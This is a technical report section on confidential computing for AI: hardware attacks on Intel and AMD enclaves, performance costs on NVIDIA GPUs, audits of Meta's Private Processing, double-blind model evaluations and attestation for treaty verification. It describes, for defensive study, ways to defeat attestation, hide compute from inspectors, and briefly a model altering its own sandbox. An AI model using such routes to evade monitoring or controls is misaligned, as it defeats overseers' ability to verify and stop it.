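Intel and AMD do not plan to fix these weaknesses in current processors. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, cited its 2021 paper, and declined to assign a vulnerability number. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also gives the threat model as the reason AMD plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine, so firmware could not solve the problem.

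The researchers reply that people buy confidential computing to protect their data from the cloud provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who could get brief access to a server, including rogue technicians, suppliers who tamper with machines before delivery, and authorities that compel the provider to cooperate. Chuang and colleagues found applications whose stated purpose is to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation report join, wherever the machine is.

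Intel's position is consistent, and the company disclosed the limits in its 2021 paper, years before these attacks. But TEE.fail is the kind of bus eavesdropping that the Confidential Computing Consortium counts as in scope. A provider's technician can also now afford the equipment, which weakens the practical case for excluding such attacks. The technology can still protect a customer from staff who have only remote access, but it does not support the broader claim that the customer no longer has to trust the provider.

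### Three places to run the server

The risk from these attacks depends on who has physical access to the server. Tamper-resistant enclosures, inspection and proof of location can each help, but in different settings.

If the model's owner guards the data centre, it can limit who enters the server room and inspect each machine on delivery and after every repair. An inspector who opens the server could find an interposer but might miss a memory module that someone modified in transit. A locked enclosure with an alarm makes it harder for a technician to tamper with the server unnoticed. These measures reduce the risk, but they do not meet RAND's condition that the TEE itself include protection against physical attack.

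Guards do not stop an attacker who extracts a PCK from a server elsewhere and uses it to request the weights over the network. The owner's list of accepted chips blocks such requests, because Intel's certificate ties each PCK to the chip it came from. An attacker might also have extracted a machine's PCK before the owner bought it, so *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting the platform's keys when the machine arrives.

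Proof of a server's location and ownership is most useful in a rented cloud, where the customer cannot seal or inspect the provider's servers. Under *TEE Anchor*, the provider signs a certificate for each of its chips, and the customer compares the certificate with the attestation report. The prototype added about 5 milliseconds to the check on TDX. The provider can also revoke a compromised machine without waiting for Intel or AMD. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work similarly but only for Intel's platforms.

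*Proof of Cloud* instead ties the VM to a TPM, a security chip that the provider certifies. *TEE Anchor* reports that this approach takes 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM report and notes that TPMs have vulnerabilities of their own. With either approach, the customer can rule out a machine on an attacker's premises, but not an attack by a dishonest technician in the provider's building.

An adversary may run the site where the server is kept. This can happen under NVIDIA's reference architecture, which puts a developer's model on a customer's own servers, or under a treaty that requires checks on a rival's data centre. Proof of location there confirms that the machine is where the adversary can open it. It is useful mainly for excluding undeclared machines elsewhere.

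*TEE Anchor* describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations keep a joint, append-only register of chips and their locations. The Alliance does not rely on the adversary's own certificates. Its members add a machine by majority vote, and can witness it in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags. A false entry would then require several organisations to make the same mistake or to collude.

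A witness or inspector, however, sees the machine only on the day of the visit. An inspector may find a DDRop board that is still in place, but after an attack like TEE.fail, the adversary can remove the interposer and keep using the key, so an inspection the next day would find nothing. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to control the server before the adversary had access to it, and then keep it in an enclosure that erases its keys if anyone opens it. HSMs offer this kind of protection for a small device, but it is harder to provide for a full server, which needs airflow, a large power supply and occasional repairs.

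Until such enclosures exist for servers, a model owner should assume that an adversary who holds the machine can get the weights. Putting the memory inside the processor's package, as NVIDIA does with the H100, would be a more lasting remedy because it leaves no exposed bus to tap. De Meulemeester and Wilke call this one of two principled fixes, but note that it is inflexible and limits the amount of memory. The other is stronger memory cryptography, which they describe as "abandoned by Intel, AMD, and Arm".

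## What the protection costs in speed and money

On NVIDIA's current Blackwell GPUs, confidential mode usually reduces a language model's throughput by less than 8 percent if the serving software is adapted to it, and often by a quarter or more if it is not. An approval from a second enclave adds about 10 milliseconds, or a third of a second if a slow security chip signs the approval.

### Where the time goes

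Memory encryption and virtualisation both slow down work on a CPU. In their 2025 comparison, Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on Intel processors and found that TDX reduced throughput by 5.5 to 10.7 percent compared with the same server without a virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine reduced it by 1.8 to 5.4 percent, which includes the effect of exits to the hypervisor that the study did not time separately. The layers that lost the most time also moved a lot of data, which suggests that memory encryption is a main cause of the additional slowdown under TDX.

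A confidential GPU calculates at almost full speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that matrix multiplication on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. But transfers from the CPU slowed from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second because they pass through encrypted buffers. Transfers that normally run in parallel also had to queue.

Protection also slows each command to the GPU, from 3.5 microseconds to 15.7 in tests by Asad and Grunseid (2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). They attribute a slowdown in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, to this delay, and say that vLLM issues about 185 commands for each round of tokens. Yin and Wang traced a similar slowdown in vLLM to six small copies per round, each taking 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03. The two papers identify different main causes, but both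 recommend giving the GPU fewer, larger jobs.

Blackwell's encryption of the NVLink connections between GPUs also slows communication. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 18 percent loss of bandwidth, and the delay for a short message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Attestation happens mainly at start-up. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for the CPU and GPU together, with the verifier on the same machine and Intel's certificates already cached. A remote verifier would take longer.

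Loading the weights can take much longer than attestation. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model into a confidential GPU with vLLM's default loader, and 8.4 seconds with a loader that ran several encrypted channels in parallel. Both runs were confidential, so the difference measures the time saved by better software, not the time added by encryption. The weights must also be decrypted from the owner's own encryption. At the 13.9 gigabytes a second that Asad and Grunseid give for one processor core, this would take 72 seconds for a terabyte of weights, though several cores could share the work.

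### The Blackwell benchmark

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. They used one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each workload with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on, then with both off. The table shows output tokens per second. MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its prompts were 1,024 tokens long and its answers 2,048, except where the table lists other lengths.

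| Model and software | GPUs | Requests at once | Unprotected | Confidential | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, SGLang without overlap | 1 | 16 | 1,195 | 1,161 | 2.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, SGLang without overlap | 1 | 64 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 | 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 | 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
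| Qwen3.5-9B, standard vLLM | 1 | 8 | 1,772 | 1,179 | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted SGLang | 8 | 8 | 892 | 896 | None |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted SGLang | 8 | 32 | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted SGLang | 8 | 128 | 6,042 | 5,717 | 5.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers | 8 | 32 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted SGLang | 4 | 32 | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |

Qwen3-8B runs much slower in confidential mode because the GPU has to wait while SGLang, another serving program, copies finished tokens back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next tokens during this copy, but in confidential mode the copy blocks the program. With 64 requests at once, the time per token rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds, and the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds. Nemotron's design prevents this overlap in either mode, so confidential mode slowed it less.

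Moving the copy to a separate thread fixes most of the problem. With that patch, Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU stayed within 0.6 percent of its unprotected speed for up to 32 requests at once, although it still lost 6.5 percent with one combination of long prompts and long answers.

With several GPUs, the loss depends on how much they communicate. MiniMax-M2.7's loss was largest on short answers because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt and much less for each token they generate. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss and kept 94 percent of the throughput. Longer prompts increased the loss only in some configurations. When the GPUs divided the model's attention layers among them, the loss grew from 9 percent with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5 percent with 32,000-token prompts. For Qwen3.5-397B, which ran without that division, the loss fell from 11.1 percent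 to 1.9 percent.

These figures are not precise to the decimal places shown. At 32 requests on eight GPUs, repeated runs gave 2.8 and 3.6 percent, while single runs of the same workload gave 1.1 and 4.8.

Training on eight GPUs took 11 to 13 percent longer in the two configurations behind the paper's headline figure, and 24 percent longer in a third configuration that used 8-bit numbers. Tinfoil (2026), another vendor, reports that training throughput fell by 18 to 32 percent.

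In Asad and Grunseid's unpatched Qwen3-8B test, confidential mode reduced power draw from 687 watts to 543 but produced 39 percent fewer tokens in the same time, which works out at about 29 percent more energy per token. They say that confidential mode does not increase energy use, but that is true only of power.

### How far other measurements agree

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent for Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs, also with adapted software. Yin and Wang, whose company Phala also works on confidential computing, used vLLM's default settings on a B300 and measured losses of 13 to 28 percent when the GPU was busy. At a low, fixed request rate the loss was only 1.1 percent, because the GPU had idle time. For one model, turning off one scheduling option raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared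 with 4,522 without protection. Most of these measurements were single runs on borrowed hardware.

The low figures therefore seem achievable, but a company should not expect them from software it has just installed. Results on the previous generation of GPUs also vary widely:

- Chrapek and colleagues lost 4.4 to 7.5 percent running Llama 2 7B on a rented H100.
- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models. They divide by the confidential speed, so the actual falls in throughput were 15.0 and 17.5 percent.
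- Schambach and colleagues found that the time between tokens on an H200 rose by 35 to 74 percent. The increase was generally larger for small batches, the groups of requests that a GPU processes together.

Wang and colleagues at Mozilla also show why an average can mislead. The larger model they tested reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it. At 32 requests, users waited 20.8 seconds for the first token on the confidential server, compared with 2.9 seconds on the unprotected one. They advise reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity on similar H100 servers.

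### When a CPU is cheaper

A small model can run in a CPU enclave without a GPU. Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues ran Llama 2 on SGX and TDX with less than 10 percent overhead (*Fortify Your Foundations*, 2024).

In the 2025 comparison, Chrapek and colleagues calculated the cost of a million tokens from Llama 2 7B using Google's spot prices, the discounted rates for spare capacity. The confidential H100 cost up to 100 percent more than TDX for the smallest batches, because a single request leaves most of an expensive GPU idle. At a batch size of 128 the costs were equal. Longer prompts also favoured the GPU. At a batch size of four, doubling the prompt length turned an 86 percent advantage for the CPU into a 10 percent disadvantage.

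The CPU's advantage is limited to small models. When the work was spread over two processors, the TDX overhead rose to 12–24 percent, partly because TDX ignored instructions about which processor's memory to use. Llama 2 70B, which needed both processors, took more than 200 milliseconds per token, a threshold that roughly matches human reading speed. A CPU could suit a small classifier that checks requests inside the governance enclave, but not a large model with many users.

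### The price of a billion tokens

Suppose the company serves one billion output tokens with MiniMax-M2.7 on the eight-GPU server, at 32 requests at once. The time needed is

hours = tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

Processing a billion tokens takes 107.4 hours on the unprotected server, at 2,586 tokens a second, and 111.4 hours on the confidential one, at 2,493. Assuming the server rents for $40 an hour in either mode, the protection adds about $160 to a bill of $4,300. With 256-token answers, it adds 27.5 hours, or about $1,100 on a bill of $6,500.

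When throughput falls, machine time rises by a larger percentage. Qwen3-8B on standard software lost 39 percent of its throughput, so the same number of tokens takes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.39), or about 1.64 times as long. The company would pay 64 percent more, which is a strong reason to patch the software first.

### The price of an approval

The cost of an approval can be estimated from its parts, most of which Sambrook and Sovio timed in their hardware-keystore prototype. A local call took about 8 milliseconds, and checking a usage counter took 1.5. A signature took 1 millisecond in software and 341 on a security chip. The governance enclave would therefore add

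8 + 1.5 + 1 = 10.5 milliseconds with a software key, or

8 + 1.5 + 341 = 350.5 milliseconds with the chip.

This is a rough estimate because the prototype did not send its calls between two confidential VMs and kept its counter in an ordinary database. Protecting the counter against rollback would take longer. If updating a counter on the chip took as long as producing a signature, the total would be about 0.7 seconds.

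In the MiniMax example, each of the 32 requests receives a token about every 12.8 milliseconds. Whether the approval matters depends on how many tokens the agent writes before each action:

| Tokens per approved action | Time to write them | Added by a software signature | Added by a chip signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 milliseconds | 82% | 2,700% |
| 20 | 0.26 seconds | 4% | 137% |
| 500 | 6.4 seconds | 0.2% | 5% |
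| 5,000 | 64 seconds | 0.02% | 0.5% |

A software signature adds little delay when an agent reasons for a few hundred tokens before paying a supplier. Requiring a signed approval for every token would reduce the agent to little more than half speed, even with the faster option.

Capacity can be a problem even when the delay for each action is small. If all 32 agents write 500 tokens per action, the server needs about five approvals a second. The chip takes 341 milliseconds to sign each one, so it can sign fewer than three a second. In Sambrook and Sovio's test with 20 agents, requests to the chip took 31 seconds on average, and 67 of 100 failed, mostly because sessions expired while the agents waited. The software version handled about 19 requests a second. Adding a language model to judge each request cut that to about 0.8 a second.

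### Costs that the benchmarks leave out

Asad and Grunseid used one server. Confidential mode slows communication between servers because it blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 normally. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) shows how much training can slow down when communication dominates. On just four GPU enclaves, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average as it did without confidential mode. For GPT-2-XL it took 41.6 times as long, or 3.03 times after tuning. Blackwell's encrypted links should help within a server but not between servers.

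The Blackwell tests all used Intel TDX, and none used AMD SEV-SNP. They did not compare TDX's two memory-integrity modes, so they did not measure the added overhead of the stronger one. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, which checks the software a machine starts with, turned off.

These figures also exclude engineering labour, which may cost a small service more than the lost speed. At the assumed $40 an hour, the eight-GPU server costs about $350,000 a year, and a 3.6 percent loss of throughput adds about $13,000. That $13,000 would pay for only a few weeks of an experienced engineer's time, and the service needs engineers to patch the serving software, maintain reproducible builds and update the list of approved measurements after every release. A company with hundreds of servers can spread the cost of this work across them.

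Monitoring is harder because the protection also shuts out the company's own engineers. NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data. The usual GPU timers become unreliable and can return negative durations. Asad and Grunseid measured a 16 percent loss on a workload whose true loss was 2 percent, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. They could time individual commands only by switching on the GPU's debug mode. An enclave in debug mode should never receive real weights, so engineers have to reproduce a production fault on a test machine with a substitute model, and some faults may not appear there.

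## What deployed systems and trial audits show

Meta's Private Processing runs WhatsApp's AI features on AMD SEV-SNP. Two security firms reviewed it before launch and found several ways for a Meta insider to get around its protection. Most of these used gaps in Meta's own software and did not require breaking AMD's processor.

### What a WhatsApp user can check

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers cannot read them. But a language model needs the text to summarise a chat, and Meta runs its larger models on servers because phones lack the hardware. Private Processing therefore sends the text to a confidential VM in Meta's data centre, which has to protect the text from Meta, the operator of the host.

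Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, describes how a phone makes a request:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it runs WhatsApp without identifying the user.
2. It contacts Meta through a relay that Fastly, a network company, operates. Meta picks a server without knowing who is asking, so it cannot easily steer one person to a compromised machine.
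3. The VM returns an attestation report that covers the phone's nonce and the VM's new public key.
4. The app checks the report against AMD's root key, a minimum firmware version and a log kept by Cloudflare, another network company. If the log does not contain the VM's software, the app sends nothing.

The log prevents Meta from quietly running a special version for one target, because that version would need its own entry. How much outsiders learn from an entry depends on the item.

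| Item in the log | Who can inspect its contents | What outsiders still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Eligible researchers | Whether each program matches its source code |
| Revocation lists | Eligible researchers | Whether Meta has withdrawn every faulty program |
| Identities of approved processors | Eligible researchers | Where a processor is and who has handled it |
| Models | Meta only | How the model behaves, beyond what its answers reveal |
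| System prompts | Meta only | What instructions the model receives |

Users can also switch on a record of their requests. It contains the messages sent, the response, the attestation report and Cloudflare's signature, so a researcher could repeat the checks later. Most people will leave the checking to the app, which Meta writes. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) points out that the app's source code is not public, although anyone can analyse the published program.

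Users also have to trust Cloudflare and Fastly not to collude with Meta. Cloudflare's log lacks a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that would let outsiders detect altered entries. Both companies have contracts with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users, so Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that the users' protection ultimately depends on the two companies' concern for their reputations.

Some text leaves the enclave by design. When a question needs recent information, the model writes a search query and the VM sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta limits each prompt to five queries of 100 characters, does not link them to the user's identity, and lets users see them or turn the feature off. Attestation can confirm that the VM runs the program with these limits, but the user has to decide whether the limits are acceptable.

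Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that enclaves have not resolved that conflict. Meta acknowledges that its Private Processing relies on different technology from end-to-end encryption and needs different security guarantees.

### What the auditors found

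*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-engineer-week review by the security firm Trail of Bits. The reviewers had the source code and access to working servers, and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group spent 115 person-days on their review and found 21 issues. The table lists some of the most serious problems from both reviews.

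| Flaw | What an attacker could have done | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| The VM loaded settings after its measurement | Make it run malicious code | Allow only a fixed set of settings, with restricted values |
| The measurement left out tables that describe the hardware | Invent a device that could read the VM's memory | Include the tables' hash in the measurement |
| The app believed the firmware version in the report | Pass off old, compromised firmware as new | Compare the version with AMD's certificate |
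| Reports contained no nonce | Reuse an old report with a stolen connection key | Put the phone's nonce in every report |
| The VM did not check the GPU's attestation | Substitute an untrustworthy GPU | Check it before the service starts |
| The app accepted old VM images indefinitely | Run an image with a known hole | Give images an expiry date |
| Any genuine AMD processor could attest | Use a key extracted from a processor elsewhere | Publish a list of approved processors (partial fix) |
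| Nobody outside Meta could reproduce the VM image | Hide a change from reviewers | Publish more source code and track dependencies (partial fix) |

The first flaw in the table was simple to exploit through LD_PRELOAD, a Linux setting that names a library to load into a program before any other. A Meta insider could have used it to load a library that copied every message to another server. The VM would still have produced a valid report with the right measurement, because the hardware computed the measurement before the VM read the setting. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to measure every input or treat it as hostile.

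Tinfoil also runs AI models in confidential VMs, and its design addresses this problem. As Gloria Z describes it, the launch measurement covers a commitment to the configuration file. A small start-up program then enforces that file, checks attached devices such as GPUs, and adds the results to the report.

Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues Trail of Bits found, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity. Hess and colleagues list two of the eight high-severity issues, the missing link to Meta's own machines and the lack of reproducible images, as only partly resolved. Trail of Bits therefore overstated the fixes when it wrote in a later article that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model.

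The link to Meta's machines is still weak because Meta enrols each server by trusting the identity it first presents. Meta can notice if that identity changes, and outsiders can check the published list for processors whose keys are known to have leaked. But the list does not prove that a processor was sound when Meta enrolled it, or that nobody has tampered with it since.

An attacker can still relay a fresh report, because the nonce only prevents replay of old ones. Meta's reports cover the phone's nonce and the VM's public key. The formal analysis of attested TLS found that this combination fails if the attacker has the matching private key. Trail of Bits now recommends attesting a value derived from the connection's handshake messages, a fix the original audit did not propose.

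The two firms also differed on physical attacks. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered them infeasible as long as the log identified the processors, partly because such attacks would take skill and custom equipment. Two months later, TEE.fail, a physical attack that needed only cheap equipment, became public. Hess and colleagues were more cautious and recommended tamper-evident protection for the servers, though they did not attempt a physical attack. Meta's staff have access to these servers, so physical attacks threaten the system's central promise.

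Software attacks on SEV-SNP have also multiplied since the reviews. Meta says it will consider disabling Private Processing if a vulnerability weakens its guarantees and no fix is imminent. *Mior* is a good test of that policy because it became public before server makers had the complete firmware fix.

This record is only partly relevant to model weights. Meta owns both the model and the servers, so it does not need to hide the weights from the host, and a model owner can learn little from the reviews about releasing a weight key to somebody else's server. The flaws still matter, because if the company from the earlier examples made the same LD_PRELOAD mistake, its cloud provider could copy the weights from a VM that had passed attestation.

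### Testing a model without seeing it

An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's usual interface has to reveal the test questions. The developer might then train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make that model's score much less meaningful. The evaluator could keep the questions secret by running the model on its own machines, but developers rarely share their weights.

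Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, use an enclave to keep both secrets. Their procedure works as follows:

1. One party rents a confidential VM with a GPU and starts an agreed program. The host party can switch the VM off, but should have no other advantage.
2. Both parties request attestation reports and compare the measurements with the values they expect.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads the tests and any analysis code.
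4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, in which case the enclave confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list.
5. When both have approved the code, the enclave runs the tests and sends the results to whichever party they agreed should receive them.

The fourth step addresses a problem that attestation does not solve. The evaluator needs to know that the developer's code will not send the questions out, but that code may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues note that even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. If every hidden operation comes from a list of functions that cannot use the network, the evaluator does not need to know the order of the operations.

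The pilot tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on Google's cloud, in an Intel TDX VM with one NVIDIA H100. One set of questions, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from a reserve held by MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed the questions in this reserve. Staff at AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set on content that would be harmful in Singapore. An earlier 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only the small, public GPT-2 model and five test questions.

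The pilot showed that two organisations could agree to the arrangement and run a proprietary model under it. Trask and colleagues did not publish the model's scores, the running time or any attempt to break the system. Their figure of less than 5 percent overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, and the overhead in later H100 tests was sometimes lower and sometimes much higher. Speed matters little for an occasional evaluation. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

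AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways:

- **The inference code.** Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions was too much work for the pilot, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or rely on the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- **The operating system.** Google publishes the source and the expected measurements, but outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds because they require Google's private signing keys.
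- **The attestation check.** Google's own service verified the hardware's report and signed the result.
- **The building.** Google owned the model and also operated the server.

The last of these is the most serious. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the hardware maker to defeat the enclave. TEE.fail contradicts this, because the attack needed no help from Intel. In the pilot, Google had both an interest in seeing the questions and physical access to the hardware. Moving the VM to an independent provider would help AVERI, but would expose Google's weights to that provider. The pilot did not test this harder case, because the weights never left Google's cloud.

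Trask and colleagues also speculate that if a model altered its own harness or sandbox, the enclave's hash would change and the VM would halt immediately. The launch measurement would not detect the alteration, because it does not change after launch. The enclave would need a separate program, which the model could not tamper with, to keep checking the running software and stop it after a change.

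An evaluation also needs to be linked to the model the public uses, because a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and deploy a different one. If the test enclave recorded a hash of the weights and the public service attested to the same hash, users could confirm that the weights matched. Gloria Z warns that the hash has to be designed carefully. Two models that behave differently could share a hash if it does not fix the order of the weights, or if the program computes it before compressing the weights to lower precision. The surrounding prompts and filters would have to match too.

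### Showing a regulator that a rule is being kept

Gloria Z proposes in a project that regulators could also use attestation to confirm that a service applies its safety filters. Her project was for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does not necessarily share her views. The attested program would record how much computing each request used and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident log. If a filter flagged a conversation, a second private system could decide what to do, so no employee would need to see the conversation.

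The commercial part of Gloria Z's argument is the most persuasive. Companies already build attestation, public logs and reviewable software because customers want private AI. A regulator could add its own checks to those systems for much less than it would cost to design new hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative, can show which model produced an answer without revealing the weights, but they slow inference by several orders of magnitude. Commercial demand has limits, though, because, as she acknowledges, a company gains little by making a consumer product secure against a state that controls the data centre.

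Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more doubtful about how soon this could work. He rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a four-level scale, from deployable today to speculative. He places the attestation of workloads on AI accelerators at the third level, "requires R&D", which he defines as plausible but without a working prototype. In principle, attestation could show that a particular safety test was run, that a developer did not train on a forbidden dataset, or that a training run stayed below a compute limit. Ansari's main objections are side channels and scale. Scale is a problem because, according to his sources, confidential GPUs cannot yet work together.

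The objection about scale is now partly out of date because Blackwell's confidential mode works across the eight GPUs in a server, but it still applies to training runs that span hundreds of servers. The double-blind pilot is a working prototype for one of the uses Ansari discusses, which is to show that a safety test took place. However, the pilot ran a cooperative developer's model on a single GPU, and Ansari already considered enclaves suitable for limited tasks like that. His rating remains reasonable for a treaty between rivals.

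When a regulator uses an enclave to check a company, the company often owns the machine. The company therefore has unlimited time alone with the hardware and could use an attack such as DDRop to falsify a TDX report.

Even an honest report covers only the enclave that made it. Suppose a treaty allows a company to run one approved model, with an approved filter, and requires a stop switch:

| What the inspector wants to know | What attestation contributes | What remains open |
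|---|---|---|
| Is this VM running the approved filter? | The measurement identifies the program | Whether the filter works, and whether someone has broken into the VM |
| Is it running the approved model? | The measured program can check the weights' hash | Whether the hash covers everything that affects behaviour |
| Is the server doing anything else? | Nothing about the other VMs | What the spare capacity is doing |
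| Does the company have other servers? | Nothing | Any undeclared site |
| Are there other copies of the weights? | Nothing | Any copy made before the weights entered the enclave |

A small amount of hidden capacity could matter. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator hides 1 percent of that capacity, it has

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second

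MIRI's proposed treaty sets a strict limit of 10²⁴ operations for a training run. At full speed, the hidden GPUs would reach that limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. An inspector who accounted for 99 percent of the machine time could therefore miss a prohibited run.

Gloria Z suggests combining attestation with other evidence. Training and inference differ in their patterns of power and network use, so metering could reveal a false declaration. An inspector could rerun randomly selected declared jobs in another enclave. The inspector could also require a calculation on the approved weights, with a deadline that a GPU could meet only if the weights were already in its memory. This would make it harder to swap in another model between checks. She regards a tight limit on unreported computing as an unsolved problem, even for a data centre known to inspectors.

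None of these measures can detect copies of the weights. A developer that trained its model outside an enclave could have copied it at any time, and no test can prove that it deleted every copy. If copies exist, a stop switch in the attested program would stop only the instances that the inspector knows about. Because anyone can duplicate a model but chips are physical objects, Gloria Z treats chips as the closest equivalent to nuclear material.

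Ansari argues that a treaty should require hardware on which tampering leaves evidence, rather than tamper-proof hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same standard to nuclear sites. He considers physical inspection the only form of verification deployable today, although it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Current servers would have difficulty meeting even this lower standard, because an attack like TEE.fail can leave no trace.

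### How close these systems come to separate enclaves

Private Processing roughly separates model weights from governance state. One VM, the orchestrator, receives each request and holds the system prompts and the thresholds for Meta's content checks. Separate VMs with GPUs run the models, including a model that checks whether a summary meets Meta's standards. The VMs attest to each other, and the log has a separate section for each VM type, so the orchestrator can refuse to connect to a VM of the wrong type.

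But the orchestrator does not sign approvals or keep licences, budgets or usage counters. It handles each request independently and writes nothing about it to storage, which protects users' privacy and leaves no user data for the host to roll back.

Meta relies on sources outside the enclave to keep the enclave's rules current. It publishes a new list of revoked software every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list expires after 24 hours. A host that held back the latest list could therefore keep a revoked program in use for about a day at most. The VM tells the time with AMD's protected time counter, which it sets from an authenticated time server when it starts. The phone also sends its own time and minimum firmware version, and the VM applies the stricter of the two policies.

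This works for rules that change a few times a day and apply to everyone. It would not protect a customer's usage counter, which changes with every request, because a value signed an hour ago could already be badly wrong. Meta may soon face a version of this problem. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* that the company is extending Private Processing to its glasses, where it will protect personal data both in storage and during tasks.

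The double-blind design puts the weights, the tests and the parties' approvals in the same enclave, so a flaw in the inference code could expose the tests or let an attacker bypass the approvals. A separate enclave could hold the approvals and release the weights and the tests only to code that both parties had accepted.

Neither Private Processing nor the pilot put a developer's weights on a server that an adversary controlled, which is the situation NVIDIA designed its reference architecture for. Neither had to preserve a budget or licence through a restart while the host tried to restore an older version.
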